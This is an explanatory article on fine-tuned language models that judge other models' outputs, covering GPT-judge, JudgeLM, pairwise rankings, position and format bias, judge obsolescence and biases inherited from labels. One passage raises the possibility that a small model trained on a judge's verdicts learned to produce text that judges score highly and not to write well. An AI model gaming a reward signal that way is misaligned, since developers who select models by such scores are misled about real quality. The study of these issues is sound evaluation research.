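# Fine-tuned language models as judges of other models' outputs, and how their biases affect model selection

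## What a fine-tuned judge is and what it decides

A judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models. Developers can fine-tune a judge by training a model further on examples of judgments, or they can prompt a general-purpose model with grading instructions. Companies and researchers use both kinds to rank models, to pick which version of a model to keep, and to choose the text that the next model trains on. A systematic error in the judge can therefore change which model people use.

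Nearly all of these systems are transformers. A transformer language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Many layers of arithmetic let each token's representation draw on the tokens before it. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the result. During training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

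Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of examples of one task. For a judge, each example pairs a question and one or more answers with a verdict. After training on enough examples, the model gives high probability to the right verdict on answers that resemble them. Its performance on other answers has to be tested, and many of the problems with judges arise on those answers.

Judges exist because open-ended answers are hard to score. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. One reference answer is that "cough CPR" is ineffective for heart attacks. A score based on word overlap with that reference would rank the false answer "cough CPR is effective for heart attacks" above the correct answer "there is no good evidence that it works", because the false answer shares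 nearly all its words with the reference and the correct one shares hardly any.

People can judge answers by more than their wording, but it takes them a long time. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that graduate-level researchers took 7.3 minutes per comparison when the two answers came from models of differing ability, and 10.4 minutes when one model had written both. Their full test of a judge requires 19,500 verdicts. They estimate that these would cost under $7 with a cheap commercial model, while people would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. The estimate for people is extrapolated from per-token rates, and the 100 days assume reading around the clock.

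### GPT-judge

The first well-known fine-tuned judge came out of the same TruthfulQA project. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on about 22,400 triples of question, answer and true-or-false label. They wrote about 6,900 of the answers themselves as references. Models generated the other 15,500, which human graders labelled. The resulting model, GPT-judge, read a question and an answer and gave a truth score, which was the probability it assigned to "yes" as the next word.

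To test the judge, they held back one family of models at a time, trained the judge on the others, and compared its verdicts with human labels. They reported 90–96% accuracy. Accuracy was 90% on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with a different architecture and a very different answer style, and 89.5% on answers from a human participant.

The 90–96% range fits the largest model in each family. Across all twenty sets of answers that Lin and colleagues tabulated, agreement ran from 79.8% to 96.2%, and the low point was a prompt that led GPT-3 to write long answers. Base rates matter as well. Most of the largest GPT-3's answers were false, so a rule that calls everything false would have agreed with the human labels 79.6% of the time; GPT-judge's 96.2% is a big improvement on that. But 94% of the human participant's answers were true, and there a rule that calls everything true would have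 beaten GPT-judge. (Kappa, a statistic that subtracts chance agreement, exists for this reason.)

GPT-judge still compared well with older automatic measures. ROUGE, which counts shared words, scored 89.0% on the largest GPT-3 model but only 68.1% on the largest UnifiedQA model, where GPT-judge scored 91.1%.

GPT-judge's training data always included all 817 questions, because its makers wanted it to grade answers to only those questions. The tests used new models' answers to the same questions, so they don't measure how well GPT-judge grades answers to new ones.

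An early warning about GPT-judge came from OpenAI within the year. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references, then tested it on TruthfulQA. (Jacob Hilton co-wrote both papers.) They used GPT-judge to grade plain GPT-3, since it closely matched human graders on that model family. For WebGPT they used human graders, even though they had cut its answers to 50 tokens to suit the benchmark, because the answers were "out-of-distribution for the automated metric", meaning unlike GPT-judge's training data. This was sensible because GPT-judge tended to go wrong on long, qualified or indirect answers, and a model that reads sources before it writes might well produce more of those.

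Few followed their example. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a study of how to steer a model towards true answers, described GPT-judge as standard practice and used it to judge LLaMA, a Meta model family whose answers were not in GPT-judge's training data. Other groups made their own copies of GPT-judge. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes doing this by sending the released labels to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and keeping the default settings.

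All of those copies ran on OpenAI's servers, on top of a base model that OpenAI then withdrew. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* gave six months' notice that the old GPT-3 models, including Curie, the base model for GPT-judge, would be shut down on January 4, 2024. Owners of fine-tuned versions would have to train replacements on a newer base. *LoFiT* (2024) and *TruthFlow* (2025), which present methods for making models more truthful, instead prompted GPT-4 with the reference answers to do the judging. The Allen Institute for AI retrained the truth judge and its companion for informativeness on Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download, and warned that the new judges might fail on new questions. TruthfulQA scores from before and after 2024 therefore come from different judges, and a small difference between two papers may reflect the judge.

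Later fine-tuned judges such as JudgeLM mostly come as downloadable weights, so users can keep running them even if the provider withdraws them. A company can still shut down judges that run only on its servers. Under its current schedule, OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with its base model, and from January 6, 2027, even existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs through the self-serve platform.

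### From verdicts to rankings

GPT-judge did pointwise judging, which means it scored one answer at a time. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. A candidate model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win. Two widely used benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, work this way. Each has a fixed set of prompts. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports 750 prompts in Arena-Hard's second version and 805 in AlpacaEval. In each benchmark, a judge compares every candidate's answers with those of the same reference model, called the anchor.

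The choice of format matters because a single judge's scores can disagree with its pairwise picks. Feng and colleagues had models score and compare the same answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores and picks matched on 68.5% of the easier pairs but only 32.5% of the harder ones. Ties may explain part of the disagreement, since two similar answers easily get the same score.

Checking whether a judge is right requires gold labels, which are trusted verdicts from human experts or from answers that a program can check. Some gold labels are less reliable than the name suggests. When Feng and colleagues showed the same harder pair of outputs to two people in opposite orders, the two verdicts conflicted about a third of the time.

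Win rates against a single anchor are simple to compare. When many models have met in many different pairings, leaderboards usually turn to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength score. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Only the gap between the scores matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 60 of 100. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the gaps are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. With C fixed at 0, B gets 0.41 and A gets 1.50. These scores predict that A beats C with odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or about 82% of the time, although the judge has not compared them. If the judge prefers A to C only 60% of the time, no three scores fit all the results, and the software finds the scores that fit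 best overall.

Rankings based on judges' verdicts can separate models by very small margins. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a live ranking run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, rates models on office-type tasks using blind pairwise verdicts. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full followed with 1857, each with an interval of about 25 points either way. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning a comparison, a nine-point lead means a 51.3% chance of winning, so a very slight bias in the judges would be enough to swap first and second place.

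Most reward models use the same formula. A reward model is a judge that outputs a number, which developers use to train another model or to pick among its answers. WebGPT's reward model learned from around 16,000 human comparisons to score answers so that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of a person preferring the first answer. Nakano and colleagues then had WebGPT write 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. People preferred these answers to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time.

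### What rests on a judge's verdict

Leaderboards are the most visible use of language models as judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests. Five of them, which carry 60% of the total weight, use a language model for at least part of the grading. In two of those five, the judge only checks answers against a known key, which is much easier than rating quality. Academic rankings often use a single judge. For example, *JudgeArena* (2026) compares eight open models on the benchmarks AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the only judge.

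Other uses are internal to the developer's own pipeline. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to grasp implied meaning, saves a checkpoint (a snapshot of the weights) after every training step and keeps the one that scores best on questions set aside for this purpose. A single judge, itself a base model of the same size as the model in training, filters the questions, supplies the training reward and produces the scores used to choose the checkpoint. The procedure keeps the final test questions out of the selection, as intended, but it does not protect against the judge's own errors, because nothing else checks the answers before the checkpoint is chosen.

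Judges that supply training rewards can have very large effects. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was trained on the verdicts of a pairwise judge. It then placed second on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts with 90.8%, against 92.4% for OpenAI's much larger o3. A second copy, trained on a pointwise judge's scores, reached 89.6% on those prompts but only 39.1% on the hard technical prompts, where the first copy reached 86.2%. The pairwise judge was also the larger of the two, so the gap can't be attributed to format alone. Because Arena-Hard's grader is itself a language model, the scores alone don't show whether the small model learned to write well or to produce text that judges score highly.

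Release checks are harder to document. The nearest public evidence is the scores that developers report with a new model, which are weaker than a pass mark that could block a release. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family, reports AlpacaEval scores judged by GPT-4.1 instead of the older GPT-4 Turbo, partly because using GPT-4.1 costs about 90% less. The paper acknowledges that a smaller lab is "incentivized to maximize the benchmark", even when the lab doesn't love the style of writing that wins. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, which would make this judge unavailable, as GPT-judge already is.

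Most judges in these examples are general models with a grading prompt. Fine-tuned judges matter most when someone needs many verdicts cheaply, mainly during model training.

### Random error and bias

A judge's errors can be random or biased. With random errors, the judge passes some bad answers and fails some good ones, and these mistakes roughly cancel over many questions. A biased judge consistently favours some answers for reasons other than quality, such as their length, so those errors don't cancel.

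GPT-judge's own results contain a neat example. On the answers of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, it disagreed with the human label about 9% of the time, yet its total came out almost exactly right: it counted 37.8% of the answers as true, and the human graders counted 37.9%. On GPT-3's long-form answers it disagreed about 20% of the time and counted 40.5% as true, where people counted 35.7%. Over 817 questions that works out at roughly 102 false answers marked true and 63 true ones marked false, which is more lopsided than coin-flipping would normally produce. The human graders had GPT-Neo slightly ahead, and GPT-judge put long-form GPT-3 in front. (The human gap, about two points, is small enough to be luck. The five-point inflation probably isn't.)

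More data reduces random error but not the judge's bias. When two models are equally good, the measured win rate typically differs from 50% by about 5 points with 100 comparisons and by about half a point with 10,000. If the judge favors one of them by 5 points, a larger sample doesn't remove that error, and the usual confidence interval around a leaderboard score doesn't account for it.

A bias that raises every candidate's score equally does not change their ranking. *Inference-Time Intervention* reports that, in a blind human check, GPT-judge slightly overrated truthfulness for the steered and unsteered models alike, because steering had barely changed the style of the answers. Bias matters for model selection when it differs between candidates. Such bias can arise because candidates' answers differ in length and style, and because some candidates are more closely related to the judge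 than others.

A fine-tuned judge can pick up a bias from its training labels or its base model, and that bias raises some candidates' scores more than others'. Those scores then determine which model, checkpoint or batch of training data is kept. If the selected model goes on to generate training data or becomes the next judge, the same bias can affect later selections. Panels of judges are meant to reduce the bias in the verdict itself, audits to measure it beforehand, and statistical correction to subtract it from the scores before anyone chooses.

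## How a judge is trained and how far its skill carries over

Developers usually fine-tune a judge by collecting examples of judgments, putting them into a fixed prompt format, and training a model to reproduce the verdicts. The judge often scores as well as a far larger model on tests that resemble its training examples, but that skill may not carry over to new questions, answers or grading formats.

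### Collecting the examples

The open judge JudgeLM is a useful example because Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) tested most of its design choices separately. They started with 105,000 questions and instructions from public datasets, collected answers from 11 open models, including LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, and picked two answers to each question at random. GPT-4 then scored both answers and gave reasons, once with a reference answer in the prompt and once without. The researchers used 100,000 of the questions for training and kept 5,000 for testing.

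The GPT-4 judgments cost about $4,000, or four cents per question. Feng and colleagues estimate that a human verdict costs roughly a hundred times as much, so developers often take their labels from a stronger model, called the teacher. But the judge then learns to agree with GPT-4, which is not quite the same as being right. OpenAI's terms also forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and the JudgeLM dataset is for academic research only.

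JudgeLM's prompt template contains the question, the two answers and, if there is one, a reference answer. The model outputs a score for each answer, then its reasons. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie. Because the scores come first, a user who doesn't need the reasons can stop the model once it has given them. On eight A100 GPUs, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM takes 3 minutes to judge 5,000 pairs without reasons and 50 minutes with them.

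Part of what a judge learns is this output format. Vicuna-13B, one of the models on which Zhu and colleagues built JudgeLM, failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the test questions before fine-tuning and on none afterward.

### Training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train on such examples. The model reads the prompt x and learns to predict the teacher's judgment y one token at a time. Training minimises

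L = − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the judgment. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Every token counts equally. A written explanation may run to a hundred tokens and the verdict to one or two, so the verdict can be a small part of what the model is optimising.

A reward model has a different last layer, which outputs a single number r instead of next-token probabilities. Each training example contains a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same question, and the loss is

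L = − log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred answer wins. It is 0.69 when the two answers score equally, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, this training doesn't determine how scores compare across questions.

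The same kind of output layer can learn yes-or-no labels. *StepWiser* (2025) describes judges that use such a layer to classify each step of a solution as right or wrong, and contrasts them with newer judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict. These newer judges can use more computation on a hard case, and *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) gives this as a reason for the recent interest in them.

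Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on two judgments of the same pair of answers, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one. It raises the probability of the right judgment relative to the wrong one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model so that the judge doesn't drift too far from it. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, with these changes in log-probability in place of the two scores. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO gives the judge examples of judgments to avoid.

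Reinforcement learning on checkable verdicts doesn't need a teacher. The judge writes its own reasoning and verdict, a program compares the verdict with the gold label, and training makes outputs with matching verdicts more probable. In GRPO, a widely used version, the judge writes several judgments of the same case, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Developers often combine training methods. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the non-reasoning judge was trained only with supervised fine-tuning, while the reasoning judge was trained first to imitate another model's reasoning and then with GRPO. The reward for a correct verdict doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a judge can also earn it with bad reasoning or a lucky guess.

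### Position and format bias in JudgeLM

JudgeLM was trained by supervised fine-tuning, and its early versions had a strong bias towards whichever answer came first. Zhu and colleagues measured this position bias by having the model judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order. A 7B model trained on 3,500 examples gave the same verdict both times on 73.5% of pairs. Its verdict shifted towards whichever answer came first on 19.8% of pairs, and towards whichever came second on 6.7%.

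Their remedy, swap augmentation, adds training examples in which the two answers and their scores are swapped. Consistency rose to 78.9%, and the shift towards the first position fell to 15.3%. Having the model explain before it scored barely changed the overall rate of inconsistency, but it split the errors more evenly between the two positions.

Format bias was another problem. A judge trained without reference answers did worse when the prompt included one, even though it had more information. Its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 75.9% to 73.1%, and the shift towards first place rose to 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by training a judge with references but dropping them at random from some examples. That judge agreed with GPT-4 76.9% of the time without references and 80.4% with them, slightly better in each case than a judge trained for that format alone.

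These numbers come from small training runs. At full scale, the remedies seem to make the judges more consistent but reduce their agreement with GPT-4. With 100,000 training examples and no remedies, the three sizes of JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 on 83.7%, 85.9% and 90.1% of pairs without references. With all the remedies, they agreed on 81.1%, 84.3% and 89.0%, but their consistency rose by 1 to 3.4 points and they could judge with or without references. The trade-off is probably worthwhile, since GPT-4 itself was consistent on only 85.8% of pairs and some of the lost agreement may have been agreement with its mistakes.

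Zhu and colleagues compare JudgeLM's 90% agreement with its teacher model to the 82% agreement among people on MT-bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. The comparison doesn't show much, because JudgeLM was trained to copy its teacher and the two figures come from different questions.

### Four early judges on one another's tests

JudgeLM's test questions came from the same pool as its training questions. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) ran a harder check, trying JudgeLM and three other open judges on one another's tests. PandaLM picks the better of two answers and was trained on GPT-3.5's labels. Auto-J can compare answers or grade a single one, and was trained on datasets of human preferences. Prometheus grades one answer at a time against written criteria, and was trained on instructions, answers and grades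 that were all written by GPT-4.

| Judge | JudgeLM test (pairwise accuracy) | PandaLM test (pairwise accuracy) | Auto-J test (pairwise agreement) | Prometheus test (correlation of scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
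| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Prometheus is the extreme case. On its own test, its scores had a correlation of 0.864 with the labels, well above GPT-4's. On JudgeLM's pairwise test, it was right 24.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among win, loss and tie. When Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and compared the two grades, its accuracy rose to 54.2%, so about half of its shortfall against GPT-4 came from the comparison format. On Auto-J's test, Prometheus did better than JudgeLM and PandaLM when it graded answers separately.

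The pairwise judges' drops overstate their loss of skill, because some tests are harder for every judge. JudgeLM fell by 14 points between its own test and PandaLM's, but GPT-4 fell by 8. JudgeLM still lost ground to GPT-4, trailing it by 2 points on JudgeLM's test, 8 on PandaLM's and 12 on Auto-J's. Auto-J beat PandaLM even on PandaLM's own test. Of the four judges, Auto-J carried its skill over best, perhaps because it had trained on both formats and many kinds of task. Its size may also have helped, since it is nearly twice as large as the 7B judges.

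The GPT-4 row also weakens a claim about JudgeLM. JudgeLM's largest version matched 75.2% of the human labels on PandaLM's test, whereas PandaLM's makers had reported 66.5% for GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues took this as evidence that a student model can outperform its teacher, here GPT-4. The later version of GPT-4 in the table scored 75.8%, slightly higher than JudgeLM.

### Are these judges just classifiers?

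Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning fits a language model so closely to one kind of example that it loses its general abilities and becomes a task-specific classifier. In their main experiment, they trained Vicuna-7B on each judge's data to write judgments. They trained DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of the size and doesn't generate text, on the same data to output only a label or a score.

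DeBERTa scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, against 82.4% for Vicuna, and the two were nearly equal on PandaLM's test. DeBERTa did much worse on Auto-J's test, 31.7% against 47.6%, possibly because its input is limited to 512 tokens and many of those examples are longer. It did slightly better than Vicuna on Prometheus's test, where the scores the two models gave correlated at 0.95 with each other but at only about 0.62 with GPT-4's.

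This shows that a small classifier is enough to do well on most of these tests, but a capable model and a narrow one can get the same score on an easy test, so the larger judges may not have lost anything. The stronger evidence for the claim is that the judges stopped following instructions. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both kept their usual format. On a test of factual accuracy, Auto-J scored 58.3% when prompted to judge factual accuracy and 59.6% with its ordinary prompt.

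Other results fit the claim less well. On SALAD-Bench, a safety test, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's score from 71.8% to 86.9%, so its instructions still affected its judgments. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's score on PandaLM's test by 27 points, but it also lowered GPT-4's by 11 points, and GPT-4 had no judge training. The four judges also trailed GPT-4 on conversations with several turns, at 49–55% against 67%, and they often preferred polished wrong answers to plainer correct ones. On balance, the evidence supports the weaker claim that these judges became much narrower, by an amount that depends on the judge and the task.

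As a remedy, Huang and colleagues also propose using the cheap fine-tuned judge for the half of cases where its confidence is highest and sending the rest to GPT-4. They measure confidence by entropy, which is low when the judge puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. They average the entropy over the judgment and subtract the base model's value to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning.

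With this arrangement, JudgeLM's score rose from 68.2% to 75.1% on PandaLM's test and from 82.8% to 96.4% on SALAD-Bench, close to GPT-4's scores at half the cost. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would also produce some of that gain, because the result should fall midway between the two judges' scores. Selecting the cases with the confidence measure gave scores between 1 and 6 points above that midpoint on the four tests.

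The method works only if the expensive judge is right on the cases where the cheap one has low confidence. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which studies small models that choose among fixed options, cites findings by Rao and Callison-Burch that such models and language-model judges make errors on the same items. Where that happens, sending a case to the expensive judge costs more money but corrects few errors.

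### The judges of 2025 and 2026

The four judges in Huang's study all learned by imitating verdicts, but the training of most newer judges goes beyond imitation. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) lists RM-R1, JudgeLRM, J1 and FARE as judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning or training on written critiques, and RubricRM, RubricARM and RUBRIC-ARROW as judges that work from explicit criteria. Reward models that output only a number, such as Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, are still standard baselines.

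Several of the reasoning judges have the correctness of their verdict as their only reward. *S2J* (2025) tries to close the gap between the problems a model can solve and the answers it can judge. Its 7B judge trained on its own outputs, without copying a stronger model, and had the best average on four benchmarks among the judges compared. (It did need a separate reward model during training, so it wasn't entirely free of outside opinion.)

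*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports some of the highest recent scores, for a judge that the developers of a model for Indian languages trained for their own use. The judge writes out a verdict and scores 90.8% on RM-Bench, against 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Most of its lead comes from the hard cases, which test whether a judge can look past style to substance. It also scores 88.3% on JudgeBench, which pairs a right answer with a wrong one on difficult questions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per judgment, that drops to 83.7%, because some judgments hit the limit before they reach a verdict. The developers haven't yet checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak Indian languages.

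Fine-tuning alone does not guarantee a good judge. *JudgePanel* (2026) compared specialised judges with general models and found that the specialised judges had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 3 to 7 points lower than the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B on all four benchmarks. The comparison is a little unfair because Llama is more than twice its size, but users do face this choice. JudgePanel's own compact judge did beat every model in the comparison. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which tested judges on quality and security tasks, advises using specialised judges only for the tasks they were built for.

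*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) suggests that fine-tuned judges can still learn to rely on the wrong cues. Its judges read the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and name the step where the error happened. On tasks that neither model had seen in training, fine-tuning raised a 1.5B model's score from 5.5% to nearly 100% and an 8B model's from 51.4% to nearly 100%. The researchers then altered the records without moving the error. The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the 8B model without fine-tuning lost 4.5.

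The judges' wrong answers all moved to later steps, mostly towards the end of the record. The judges had learned to rely on where the agent's written reasoning stopped, which gave away the answer in the original records. Testing on held-out tasks didn't expose the problem, presumably because those records gave away the answer in the same way. A developer who ran only that test would have believed the judge was almost perfect.

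### Judging stronger models' answers

A judge is trained on answers from the models that exist when its developers build it, but people mostly want it to evaluate newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how this gap affects a judge's performance. Their main dataset was DeepScaleR, which contains 40,000 competition-style maths problems with known answers. They had nine models answer each problem 20 times and split the models into two groups. The four weak models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17–26% of the problems. The five strong and mostly newer models, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42–50%.

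Each test case paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. The researchers trained three base models as judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B), each with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with DPO, and with both, using GPT-4o as the teacher. To keep self-preference out of the results, they never trained a judge on answers from its own base model. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation, so a judge choosing at random each time would score 25%.

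For every combination they trained an old judge on the weak models' answers and a new judge on the strong models' answers, about 70,000 examples each, and compared them on questions that neither had seen:

Future-proofing = old judge's accuracy on strong answers − old judge's accuracy on weak answers

Gain from retraining = new judge's accuracy on strong answers − old judge's accuracy on strong answers

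Backward compatibility = new judge's accuracy on weak answers − old judge's accuracy on weak answers

| Base model | Training | Future-proofing | Gain from retraining | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT + DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
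| Ministral 8B | SFT + DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT + DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

Every old judge did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on the strong models' answers, and Singh and colleagues conclude that current judges are not future-proof. But the strong models' answers may be harder to judge. The base models, before any judge training, also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on them, and in four of the nine cases the fine-tuned judge lost fewer points than its base model.

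The new judges are better evidence that the answers a judge is trained on matter. Eight of the nine did worse on weak answers than on strong ones, by 1.3 to 3.4 points, although the base models had done better on the weak answers. Difficulty therefore can't explain the reversal. It can't explain the gain from retraining either, because both judges grade the same answers. All nine gains are positive, but they are only 0.3 to 2 points with supervised fine-tuning alone, compared with 4 to 7.6 points for the recipes that include DPO.

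Replacing the old judge with the new one changes performance on older models' answers only slightly, from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. The choice of training recipe matters far more. On weak answers, Mistral 24B scored 40.8% without fine-tuning, 47.5% with SFT, and 71.4% with both SFT and DPO.

Singh and colleagues also tried training the old DPO judges for one more pass on strong answers, which takes less compute than retraining from scratch. On strong answers, the updated judges were 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points more accurate than the old ones, and the judges trained from scratch were still about 4 points ahead of them. These raw accuracies don't support the paper's claim that the update removes most of the advantage of retraining from scratch. The near-zero figures behind that claim are the gains over the old judge, not the remaining gap. A longer update might do better, since the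 judges trained from scratch had three passes over the strong answers.

Judges lost the most accuracy on new questions. The researchers compared accuracy on fresh answers to training questions with accuracy on fresh answers to new questions. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judge did worse on the new questions, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. Mistral 24B, trained on strong answers with SFT and DPO, fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. Its base model scored about 38% on both sets, so the new questions weren't harder. The judge had probably learned something about the training questions, perhaps their answers, that didn't help it with new ones. This knowledge is useful for a benchmark with a fixed list of questions, as with GPT-judge, but not elsewhere.

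The effects on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 14 fields, are in the same direction but smaller. Old judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong answers, retrained judges gained 1.3 to 4.4 points, and judges lost 1.2 to 4.5 points on new questions. Both datasets have checkable answers, and both answers in each pair come from the same model. The study therefore measures how well judges spot errors in newer models' work, but does not test whether they favour one candidate model over another.

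### Replacing a judge with a newer version

Retraining a judge or switching to a newer general model keeps the judging up to date, but either may change the scores for reasons unrelated to the candidates. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using prompted judges rather than fine-tuned ones. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four sets of judgments.

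Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a reliable improvement after correction for the number of tests. Both were steps from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference. No judge was best on every dataset, and on PandaLM's test the largest Qwen3 scored 76.9% while the smallest scored 77.9%.

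Two judges with similar accuracy could still favour different candidates. If each is right on 85% of pairs, they could disagree on as many as 30%. The sets were also fairly small, from 200 to about 2,000 examples, so a real change of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the search for a cheaper judge to use in training Apertus, an open model family. It compares the existing judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, with two smaller and newer Qwen models, all given a grading prompt. Qwen3.5-35B scored slightly higher than the existing judge on JudgeBench, at 79.1% against 77.5%. But on RewardBench 2, a broader test, its accuracy on cases with several equally good answers was only 44%, against 76% for the existing judge. The developers chose Qwen3.6-27B, which matched or beat the existing judge's average on all three of their benchmarks, though it was 6 points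 worse at telling whether an answer stays on the question and 3 points worse on safety.

A team that has to change judges halfway through a comparison can save the earlier candidates' answers and have the new judge score them too.

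## Biases a judge takes over from its labels and its base model

A fine-tuned judge can pick up a bias from the people who labelled its training data, from a stronger model used to label it, or from its own base model. Fixing the bias requires knowing its source, because better labels can correct a bias learned from labels but may not remove one that the base model already had.

### Human labellers

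People who compare answers have tastes that go beyond quality, and a judge trained on their choices learns those tastes too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for them in 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. Jargon had a smaller advantage, at 54.4%. (The paper treats all these labels as human, but Skywork also draws on OffsetBias, a dataset with deliberately bad answers written by GPT-4, so people probably didn't supply every label.)

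Training with the Bradley–Terry loss can pass a preference for lists from the labels to the reward model's scores, and selection can then amplify it. When two answers differ only in formatting, the loss is lowest if the reward model scores the list ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64 points higher, because that gap reproduces the 65.5% preference in the labels. But a judge used for selection always picks the higher-scoring answer, so a roughly two-to-one preference in the labels can become a near-certain win for lists when the answers are otherwise equal.

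Bharadwaj and colleagues made controlled pairs of answers to measure what reward models had learned. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. The features were length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. Four reward models trained on Skywork scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair.

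The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. The rate was only about 15% for lists, where the models seem to have learned a preference that people share, but over 50% for jargon and vagueness. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Training may have amplified a small imbalance in the labels, as in the calculation above, or the base models may have rated technical-sounding text highly from the start.

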